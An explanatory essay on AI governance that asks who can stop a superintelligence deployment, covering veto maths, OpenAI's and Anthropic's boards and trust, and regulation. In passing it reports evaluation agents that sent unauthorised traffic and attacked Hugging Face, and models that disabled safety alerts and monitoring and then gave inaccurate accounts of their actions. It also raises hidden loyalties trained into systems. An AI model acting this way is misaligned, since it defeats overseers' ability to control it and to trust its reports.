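In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues turn several of these conditions into questions for AI companies. They ask who inside an organisation can stop a deployment, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. They accept an answer only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. They call an untested power to stop "a claim, not a fact". A company that admits it has neither used nor tested a stop gives a better answer than one that describes its procedures.

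Reviewers who have the power to stop a deployment may still not use it. The Swiss financial regulator, for example, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Rehearsing a shutdown would show whether the reviewers know whom to call, whether the system shuts down and how long that takes, but not whether they would dare to stop a system worth hundreds of billions of dollars while its owner insisted that a rival was about to win. A company could also stage the rehearsal on a system it did not much want to deploy. A rehearsal would be more convincing if it came without warning and interrupted something the company cared about.

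Rosenbacke and colleagues are more interested in how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them than in the number of stops. They do not want companies to compete over stops, since frequent stops could mean either vigilant reviewers or careless developers. They would also publish how long each system took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review it had defined beforehand. Checking need not be faster than building. The danger sign is a growing backlog, where a company starts on the next system before anyone has resolved the serious questions about the last one.

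The incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how such a backlog can arise. Engineers there noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Outside reviewers would probably have taken longer, because the engineers worked inside the company and had access to its records. A superintelligence could also do far more in two months than these agents did.

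The reviewers proposed in the paper would have a published list of actions they could block: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The list covers most kinds of deployment, but a company could argue that its own research department was a closed environment and give a superintelligence control of it without the reviewers' approval. The contract would have to rule this out explicitly.

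Nobody has tried this proposal. Rosenbacke and colleagues collect fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the two keys needed to launch a nuclear missile, but say these are illustrations and do not prove that the same methods would work for AI. At first, they ask companies only to publish their answers, because one company can do that without waiting for the others to agree. Contracts would come next, but they think laws will eventually be needed, since a company facing a costly stop could withdraw from a contract or move the work abroad. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, and so may benefit if companies take up their ideas.

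### How much do three vetoes help?

Suppose a reviewer catches an unready system 60 per cent of the time and wrongly objects to a ready one 10 per cent of the time. If three such reviewers judge independently and each has a veto, all three miss an unready system 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so together they block 93.6 per cent of unready systems. They also block 27.1 per cent of ready systems, because the chance that none of them raises a false alarm is 72.9 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

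Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, a fair reading of the evidence gave a system a 0.70 chance of success, but the public required 0.90 because failure would be nine times as bad for them as success would be good. The table shows the results of applying different rules to that system, counting a blocked deployment as zero. With no review, the expected value to the public was −2.

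| Rule | Unready systems caught | Ready systems blocked | Chance of success once approved | Expected value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 10% | 0.84 | −0.45 |
| Majority of three | 64.8% | 2.8% | 0.87 | −0.27 |
| Three vetoes | 93.6% | 27.1% | 0.96 | +0.34 |
| Three vetoes, shared blind spot | 69.8% | 27.1% | 0.85 | −0.31 |

Only three fully independent vetoes bring the chance of success above 0.90. A majority vote blocks far fewer ready systems but approves too many unready ones when failure is this harmful. A fourth veto would raise the expected value only slightly, to 0.39, and a fifth would lower it by blocking too many ready systems.

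The last row shows what happens if reviewers all rely on the company's test report, and the fault is missing from that report in 30 per cent of unready systems. A reviewer who spots six in seven of the faults that do appear still catches 60 per cent overall. But all three reviewers miss the hidden faults, so together they catch only 69.8 per cent, and even a hundred reviewers could not exceed 70. Their false alarms still add up as before, so the public would bear the false alarms of three reviewers and get little more protection than one provides.

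Shared loyalties have a similar effect. If two of the three signatories approve whatever the chief executive wants, the group catches 60 per cent of unready systems, the same as one independent signatory. If all three fear dismissal and each keeps quiet about half her objections, they catch 65.7 per cent.

A company could also get an unready system approved by resubmitting it. If it submits the same system ten times and gets a fresh, independent judgement each time, the chance that all three reviewers approve it in at least one round rises from 6.4 to about 48 per cent. This is another form of the auditor shopping that Gujarat's plants practised. False alarms do much less harm if a company can fix a blocked system and try again, but it should have to show what it changed, and the earlier objections should stand until somebody answers them.

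These percentages are invented, and nobody knows how often real reviewers would catch an unready superintelligence. The general lesson is that the three reviewers should work independently. Each could design her own tests, use a different method and write down a provisional verdict before talking to the others. One of the older mechanisms in *Who Can Say No?* is a Talmudic rule that the accused went free if every judge voted to convict, because judges who found nothing in his favour had stopped looking. Applied literally, this rule would block any deployment that all three reviewers approved. But if they quickly and unanimously approved something as uncertain as a superintelligence, that would be a good reason to check whether they had all relied on the same report.

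### Could outsiders understand the system?

Aviation regulators delegate so much to manufacturers partly because the builders know their product best. But a reviewer can notice that a claim about a system lacks support without being able to build the system, and the company can carry the burden of proof. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA set up a separate engineering centre that drew on specialists from across the country for independent tests and analysis.

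This answer is weaker when the builders are AI systems. If no human at the company understands how the latest system works, outside reviewers won't either, and they may have to rely on AI tools to examine it. If those tools came from the same company, they could share the system's faults or hidden loyalties, and the reviewers would again have only one source of evidence. When neither side can explain the system well enough to meet standards set in advance, the reviewers should refuse to sign off. They should do so even if refusing could let a rival get ahead, because a rival's progress doesn't improve the evidence about the system.

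### Could the reviewers become too powerful?

A veto over deploying a superintelligence would be valuable in itself. A reviewer could demand money for her approval, or insist that the system favour her country or political party. She might also block a sovereign, a superintelligence that acts autonomously, if it would reduce her influence. Moving the decision from a chief executive to a small committee could therefore create several conflicts of interest in place of one.

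The obvious protection is to let reviewers stop a deployment but not direct it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the tribunes of ancient Rome, who in their account could forbid things but not run them. Similarly, a reviewer should have no authority to give the system orders or choose whom it serves. But a reviewer could still demand something in return for approval. Requiring written reasons based on the published criteria would help, as would choosing reviewers by lot shortly before they start, which leaves less time for anyone to make a deal with them.

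Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a quick appeal, and a short emergency stop that only a separate independent body could extend. They accept that this body would need oversight too, as would any body overseeing it. They suggest that its members serve fixed three-year terms and that no contributor provide more than a fifth of its funding. An appeal body that usually sides with the developer would bring back the original problem, so its members need to be as independent as the reviewers.

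### Could the developer win them over?

The House investigators blame the 737 MAX crashes partly on regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The Gujarat trial gives some reason for hope, because the same auditors behaved differently when their incentives changed. But it lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who checked the auditors might eventually start colluding with them. Even under the new rules, 39 per cent of the auditors' readings for particulate matter fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers'.

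Capture could also take a form that pollution auditors don't face. If deployment succeeds, whoever controls the superintelligence may be able to reward everyone who approved it and punish everyone who refused. A fixed term and a guaranteed salary protect a reviewer only while courts can enforce them. Secret ballots would make objectors harder to identify, though a system with access to the reviewers' messages might still identify them. A reviewer who expects one person to end up in control therefore has a personal interest in pleasing that person, even if the company has never paid her.

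## Who can stop a deployment at the leading AI companies today?

As of late 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic normally make the final decision on whether their companies' systems are safe enough to deploy. Other people at both companies can see the evidence or give advice, and a few can stop a deployment in certain circumstances. Companies tend to call all of these powers oversight, which makes them easy to confuse.

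### OpenAI's chief executive and its safety committee

OpenAI sets out its procedure in its Preparedness Framework. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, or a designated alternative, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, the company's leaders can decide without the group's advice, so the group cannot delay a decision by withholding it. A leader with a private stake could therefore hear that the risk was too high and deploy anyway.

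Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years and took part in discussions about the first version of the framework. Its most severe risk level, "Critical", covered systems that could endanger humanity, for example by doing AI research without human help and setting off runaway self-improvement. According to Saunders, the first draft left open whether OpenAI would release a system that it knew was at this level. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a promise not to release systems at the two highest levels unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted it. He credits the company for this but was still uncomfortable that the chief executive could override the advisory group and that nobody outside the company had a defined role.

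This is one former employee's account, and he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders by the time he resigned. But he objected to the chief executive having the final say, and that has not changed. Saunders also describes agreements that OpenAI gave departing staff, under which they could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI could have dismissed a dissenting member of the advisory group and then used such an agreement to stop them from warning the public or the government. It backed away from the agreements after they became public.

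Saunders concluded that a high-risk decision should, at minimum, involve people without a conflict of interest, and not be left entirely to people with "vast amounts of money and/or power at stake". Such rules don't usually mention power. The rule is still modest, because disinterested people can take part in a decision without being able to stop it.

He also wants independent parties to review the case for deployment, and suggests that the benefits should perhaps be ten times the costs, to allow for errors in the calculation. In the earlier example, where failure is nine times as bad as success is good, this margin would raise the required probability of success from 0.90 to about 0.99. The leader in that example had a private prize and a bias that together made her six times too lenient, measured in odds. With the margin, she would deploy only if a fair reading of the evidence put the probability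 of success at about 0.94 or higher, which is still stricter than the public's threshold of 0.90. But the rule would also block many systems that the public should want, and she could abandon it at any time unless someone else enforced it.

A committee of OpenAI's board can now overrule the chief executive, Sam Altman, on whether to release a model. Altman was a member of this Safety and Security Committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024. He left that September, when OpenAI turned it into an oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In October 2025, OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose. As part of that change, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum lets the committee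 halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 per cent of the company but can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined in September 2026, sit only on the foundation's board. Christiano can observe the company's board but not vote on it.

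Christiano is much more worried than most people who oversee AI companies. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and thought that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. According to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, he was a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's directors in 2023, which suggests that companies consider few people qualified for this work. He wrote that joining OpenAI was not an endorsement of its safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is unproven by that standard, since OpenAI does not appear to have announced that the committee ever halted a release Altman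 wanted.

Keeping Kolter and Christiano off the commercial board makes them less likely to think like shareholders, but it does not remove their stake in the power a superintelligence would bring. If OpenAI built one, the foundation could choose the directors of the company that controlled it, so a seat on the foundation's board would be very valuable even to someone who owned no shares.

It is also unclear how far the committee's authority extends to internal use. The memorandum specifically allows it to halt a release. The committee can also require changes to safety procedures, which might include limits on how OpenAI uses a model itself, but executives could dispute that interpretation. Blocking a public release would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because they were part of one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

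### The board that dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Few company boards have had so much formal freedom to do this. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Altman had helped design a structure under which the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. But Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed for his return. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

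The episode shows that a board with the authority to remove a chief executive may be unable to make the removal last. It is weaker evidence about whether a board could stop a deployment over safety, because an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than safety concerns, had prompted the dismissal. Staff might have supported a board that published evidence of a dangerous system, or they might have turned against it sooner if stopping the system had threatened the value of their shares.

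Altman had told a Senate hearing that May that he held no equity in OpenAI. A check of his shares would have found little conflict of interest, although he had a great deal to gain from running the company. The investors and staff who had a financial stake then helped him keep his job. A leader who mainly wants power can have powerful allies who mainly want money, so even rules that cover only shares may do some good.

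Staff had so much influence in 2023 because the company could not work without them. If AI systems take over their work, a future board could more easily ignore a threat to resign. But a chief executive who defied the board could ignore it too, so staff could no longer protect the directors by threatening to leave.

### Anthropic's executives and its trust

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, gives the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and deployment can go ahead. In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders. While he holds it, both decision-makers are co-founders. After deciding, they share their decision, the risk report and internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

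The report needs approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's system adds little danger because other companies' systems are already dangerous. Requiring outside approval here is sensible, given the temptation to exaggerate the threat from rivals. But the procedure doesn't say who judges whether the argument has played a major role, so the executives may be the first to decide whether they need approval.

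Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer quoted by Stokel-Walker, had not seen any explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. The board does have a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

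Anthropic's policy covers some internal use, but the review can come after deployment. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, rather than with each new model. The reports cover an internal model if it poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models did, and always cover models that do large-scale research autonomously. If Anthropic recognises between reports that it is using such a model, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

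Anthropic has stricter rules for outside reviewers. Reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone who works there, and the trust must approve each reviewer. Anthropic must commission a review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research, or when the trust asks for one. Reviewers see nearly everything and publish their opinion, but they cannot stop a deployment. They have 30 days from receiving the report to comment, so their comments may arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

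One passage of the policy deals with power, recommending that once AI can automate AI research, companies should prevent all staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on how people may use it. This would make it harder for an executive to secretly use a powerful system for personal ends. However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone. Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for misconduct by insiders or training that departs from its published principles. That could help expose an AI secretly trained to be loyal to an executive, provided that the people who read the results do not depend on that executive.

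### What the trust and the founders control

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it set up the trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors balance profits against the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. The trust's five trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to provide some of that accountability by choosing directors.

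La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that Anthropic's trust elects three of the board's seven directors by itself, and that shareholders elect another three in votes the founders control. The trust nominates the seventh director, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders will probably control that committee. The common claim that the trust controls four seats leaves out this consent requirement.

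Nasdaq normally requires nominating committees to consist only of independent directors. Anthropic is exempt because the trust can elect a majority of its board, and the company is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to KSL. Amodei, who is also a founder, can therefore help limit the trust's power over the board.

Anthropic's trust could not stop a deployment by dismissing the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to persuade the directors, or replace the three directors whose seats it controls and then win over one more. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that the trustees cannot decide everyday matters and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. The trust might eventually change who runs Anthropic, but it could not act quickly enough to stop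 a deployment planned for next week unless the directors were already willing to act.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share held by a company called Founder LLC. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use this share, so any four can direct it. The share carries no right to profits or assets. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* adds that the founders' voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own, and that issuing more shares will not dilute it.

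This special share outvotes every other share in the company on general matters, but a check for financial conflicts would find nothing wrong with it because it is worth no money. The founders also own ordinary shares, and they have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. That promise greatly reduces what they personally gain if the company becomes richer, but it doesn't reduce their voting power.

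The founders' arrangement is still safer than giving the same votes to one person, because four of the seven founders have to agree. How much safer depends on how independently they think. All seven worked together at OpenAI before founding Anthropic, and two are siblings.

The trustees' lack of a financial interest protects against commercial pressure, but it does not make them impartial about who controls a superintelligence. A trustee helps to choose the people who would oversee it, and could gain status, access to its abilities or a say in its purpose. She might approve an early deployment because it would make the trust more important, or oppose one that would transfer the trust's influence to a government. Frazier calls the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to choose the first trustees, and Anthropic's original plan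 was for trustees to elect their successors. Such elections make the trustees less dependent on the founders over time, but also let a small group keep its influence without answering to anyone outside.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards needed at each, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omitted this promise.

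Anthropic explains that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

The argument can be correct. In the earlier example where a rival had a 60 per cent chance of deploying first, a person with no private stake should skip further testing and deploy at once if the rival's chance of success is below about 53 per cent, and wait if it is higher. The decision therefore depends on whether the rival is much more careless than the company or about equally careless, and the bias blind spot makes this hard for the company's leaders to judge.

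Saunders suggests that a company that thinks it is in a race should write down beforehand when it would stop, and should keep checking how close its rivals really are, so that it does not "race its own shadow". Anthropic has partly done the first in its policy. It promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay if necessary, if it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But the promise does not apply when Anthropic lacks clear evidence of a lead, and companies in a race usually don't know how close their rivals are.

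Anthropic later made some changes in the other direction. Anthropic (2026) notes in its revision log that an April update makes clear the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. The company is still not required to pause. Later that month, it gave the trust the right to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which improves the trust's access to good advice.

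Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts the new approval points for executives, the board and the trust among the most important commitments. But he notes that the company can change the policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, whose consent it does not need.

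Anthropic may have dropped the pledge because it thought withdrawing a promise openly was better than breaking it later, so it would be unfair to conclude that its leaders did it for power. But the pledge was supposed to bind the company when stopping became expensive, and the company removed it before that happened. Any promise has this weakness if the people it restrains can rewrite it, whatever their motives.

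### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on committees inside Google to review the safety case for a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability, under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version extends this review to some large-scale internal uses, so it covers more than OpenAI's explicit power to halt a release. But the reviewers work for Google, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal.

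Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's controlling shareholder, chairman and chief executive. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that he holds shares with extra votes. Directors can advise him to stop a deployment, but he can replace them at the next election.

Elon Musk is in a similar position at xAI, which is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that SpaceX's stock market listing in 2026 concentrated power in his hands, whereas Anthropic's listing divides it among seven founders. Nobody at SpaceX seems able to refuse him the way his partners at OpenAI could refuse his terms in 2017.

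At Meta and xAI, a safety committee with no financial interest would still depend on the person with the most to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic have given some authority to people whom the chief executive cannot easily dismiss. This is better, but it relies on people who have not yet had to use that authority against a determined leader.

### What can outsiders do?

Anthropic's stock market listing has given outside shareholders more information. Its prospectus devotes nearly 100 pages to risks, including the possibility that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Gadinis expects shareholders' questions to bring out more. But outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders, and many of these shareholders will want the company to deploy its products sooner.

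Four other arrangements give outsiders access to what a company is doing, and some of them go further.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | Can they stop a deployment? | Is internal use covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Examine systems from inside the company | No, as far as the companies have said | It can be, if the company allows it |
| White House accord | Review the company's controls as its auditor | No | Unclear |
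| California's law | Read safety plans and receive reports | No, but the state can seek fines | Yes, through reports to the state |
| EU's AI Act | Demand information, test models and impose fines | Yes, on the European market | Mostly not |

In September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to host embedded evaluators. If the company lets them look, these evaluators might see who is giving a system orders and what its training rewards, which could make them especially useful for detecting whether decision-makers stand to gain power from a deployment. As reported, neither company has promised them a veto, and a company that invited evaluators voluntarily could presumably ask them to leave. They could still raise the alarm, but that would help only if someone with the authority to stop the deployment heard it in time.

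Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police" through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, but that person would presumably answer to him.

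State laws are binding, but they mostly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is one of the few rules anywhere that clearly cover internal use. But the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company like Anthropic, which investors were expected to value at about $1.5 trillion. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies largely on disclosure and fines. Legislators in several states have proposed mandatory outside audits, the kind of rule that Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken.

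An audit law would improve auditors' access and advice, but the chief executive would still decide whether to deploy unless the law made deployment conditional on the auditor's approval. The law might also define independence only financially, in which case an auditor who hoped for a government post from whoever ended up controlling the system would still count as independent.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers over these companies' models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test the most capable general-purpose models itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It can also order a company to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. The Commission would not control an American company's superintelligence, so it has much less to gain from deployment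 than the company or the American government.

Those powers have a large gap because the EU's law mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. It generally leaves out models that a company uses only for internal processes, and it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission could therefore keep a superintelligence off the European market while the company used it in California to run its research, or the Pentagon used it to plan operations. California might receive a summary of the company's risk assessment, but neither SB 53 nor the EU's law would require anyone outside the company to approve the deployment first.

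## Can the prize be removed from the decision?

Recusal and independent sign-off change who judges whether a superintelligence is ready, or give someone else the power to object. Another approach keeps the same judge but ensures that she gains little by approving deployment. In the threshold model, this means shrinking B, the private prize that lowered the probability of success she required from 0.90 to 0.75. A smaller prize would also give her less reason to fight anyone who tried to overrule her.

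### Rules that hide who will benefit

Constitutions have long used this approach on a small scale. *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) examines rules that make officials uncertain who will gain from a decision, so that a selfish official cannot tell which choice would favour her. The name comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they would be in the resulting society. Officials do know who they are, so actual rules usually hide which decisions would benefit them. For example, a stock market regulator who puts her savings in a blind trust doesn't know which of her rulings would make her richer.

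A delay can have a similar effect. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution delays any change in congressional pay until after the next election of representatives, so members who vote for a pay rise can't be sure they will still be in office to collect it. But most House members who seek re-election win, and two-thirds of senators don't face that election, so many members can be fairly confident that they will be.

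The same weakness would matter a lot for a superintelligence. Suppose a leader is deciding whether to approve a system that would give her a prize of 2 if she controlled it, but somebody else may end up in control. If she has a one-in-ten chance of controlling it, her expected prize is 0.2 and her threshold rises to 0.88, close to the public's 0.90. If her chance is nine in ten, her threshold is only 0.76.

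A delay could also remove a president's reason to rush a system out before an election she might lose. If nobody could command the system until after the election, deploying it early would no longer improve her chance of getting the prize, so she would do better to wait for the tests. But the rule would have to prevent her from using the system before the election, or she could use it to win.

Conflict-of-interest rules, in Vermeule's distinction, work the other way, by making the decision-maker certain she will not benefit. In 1791, at Robespierre's suggestion, the assembly writing France's new constitution barred its members from the first legislature elected under it. A modern version could bar anyone who approves a superintelligence from commanding it or working for whoever does. Yet Robespierre stayed influential through the Jacobin Club, and he won a seat in the next national assembly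 in 1792. Someone who gives up formal command of a superintelligence could likewise keep her influence through a friend who holds it, or through a secret loyalty to her in the system.

Hiding or removing the benefit also takes away officials' motive to act. Vermeule suggests that this helps to explain why the US Constitution puts more veil rules on Congress than on the president. The framers feared that Congress would do too much and the president too little. With a superintelligence, the greater fear is that officials will act too soon, and the president has the most to gain, so the framers' reasoning would now favour stricter rules for presidents.

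### Sharing the money

Money is the easiest part of the prize to give away. In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would promise to donate much of its profits if they ever reached a set share of the world's economic output. This promise costs a company little early on, when it probably doesn't expect to have to pay.

Anthropic has started to do something similar with its shares. In October 2026 it said it would put 5 per cent of them into a public benefit fund, which could support charities, pay particular groups of people directly or help workers affected by AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund would receive another 2 per cent, at the board's discretion, for every 50 per cent increase in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline. If these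 increases compound, a tenfold rise in value includes five of them, which could bring the fund's stake to 15 per cent. The initial stake, the founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their wealth and a scheme to match employees' donations would together dedicate about 20 per cent of the company to public purposes.

None of this gives the public any control over Anthropic's systems. The company would own the fund outright, and when it announced the plan it had not yet explained how it would govern the fund, according to Sultan and Shah in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. The founders still have 50.1 per cent of the votes. If a quarter of a leader's prize of 2 is money and the rest is power, giving away 80 per cent of the money reduces the prize to 1.6 and raises her threshold only from 0.75 to 0.78.

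A fund like this could even add to the power of whoever chooses its grants, although Anthropic has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political donations. Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public. He runs a competitor, but his suggestion would avoid this problem.

Sharing profits may do more to reassure rivals than to restrain the winner. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams took fewer risks when they minded losing less, and a guaranteed share of the winner's profits would make losing less painful. But this works only if rivals believe the winner will pay. A court can enforce a contract against a very rich company, but perhaps not against one whose systems run the army.

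### Settling control in advance

People can agree on limits to power more easily before they know who will have it. AI companies are in roughly this position while none has a clear lead. They could agree now on who may give a superintelligence orders, which orders nobody may give, and how these powers pass to a successor. The person who later judged the system ready would then know that approving it would not put her in command.

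OpenAI's 2018 charter made a promise with a similar purpose. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Leaders who expected to keep that promise would have less reason to rush. But they would also judge whether a rival was careful enough to deserve their help, and given the bias blind spot, they would probably approve few rivals.

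A promise about control is also weak if the people it restrains can rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. It would be stronger if any change needed the consent of those it would harm, such as rival companies or other governments. Changes could also be delayed for several years, much as changes to congressional pay are delayed, so that the people making them could not be sure of benefiting.

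Courts could enforce such an agreement until someone controlled a system powerful enough to defy them. After that, the outcome would depend on whose instructions the system accepted. The agreement therefore has to shape the system's training and access controls, and outsiders have to check both before the final tests begin. Whoever gains control under the agreement may still press for quick approval, so the testers must be independent of them too.

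### If the system served everyone

Yudkowsky suggested a more radical solution in 2004, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, his paper on a sovereign that would act on humanity's idealised wishes. One of his aims was to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the "initial dynamic", the process the system starts with. If every builder would start the same process and get the same result, it would matter much less who finished first.

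This design could appeal to people who disagree about almost everything else. A devout believer and an atheist might each expect humanity to come round to their view if it knew more. Neither would then need to seize the project to get the future they wanted, or have much to fear if the other built the system. If the design worked, it would remove most of the builder's power and her rivals' fear of it. No person would be ruling, so there would be no ruler to restrain afterwards.

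But to turn this idea into a working system, the builder must decide whether it should count only people now alive, how it should predict what they would think if they were wiser, and what it should do when their wishes conflict. Each choice could lead to a very different future. Even if she is honest, bias might lead her to conclude that humanity's deepest wishes are much like her own, just as the law students sincerely thought a fair settlement was one that favoured their client.

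She also decides when the design is finished. If a version predicts a future she dislikes, she can call this a fault and keep working until a version predicts one she likes. Meanwhile, she would probably have systems more obedient than this one helping her build it, and those could give her power in the usual way. Rivals who understood this would still have good reason to fight over who builds it.

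The builder could partly address some of these problems by publishing her rules for whose wishes count and when the work is finished before she sees any predictions, and by letting rivals check that the system she launches follows them. Yudkowsky's argument seems right about a finished system that everyone can verify, but it gives much less protection while one group is still building the system.

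### Systems that refuse to help

A less ambitious system would obey its operators in most things but refuse to help anyone seize power. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Training like this would preserve the protection that such refusals provide, even if machines replaced the soldiers.

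If it worked, it would reduce the power a leader could expect from deployment. It also would not rely on courts once the system was powerful, because the system itself would refuse. But anyone who can retrain the system can remove the refusal. AI companies also make less restricted versions of their models for testing, and a leader might use one of those. Or she could divide her plan into tasks that look harmless separately, asking one copy to draft emergency regulations and another to arrange troop movements.

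Many of the hardest cases would involve orders that might be legal. A president who postpones an election during a real emergency may be protecting voters or trying to keep power, and the system would have to judge which. Governments have reason to avoid buying a system that might refuse orders in a crisis, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. A system that refused too readily could also be dangerous, for example if it mistook a legitimate order to shut down for an attempted coup.

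It is also unclear whether current training is reliable enough to ensure that a model would refuse to help with a coup. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October. While helping to repair OpenAI's systems, two of its models wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring, then gave inaccurate accounts of what they had done. These incidents are a reason to doubt that training alone could guarantee a refusal, though they don't show that a model would help with a coup.

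### Granting authority in small steps

A superintelligence could get authority in small amounts that expire unless somebody outside the project renews them, rather than getting broad authority at once. It might begin by analysing records, then propose actions, and later carry out actions that people can easily reverse. Belfield describes a similar progression for regulation before deployment. Companies would first tell the government about their largest training runs and assess the risks. Later they might need approval for each run, and eventually for deployment as well.

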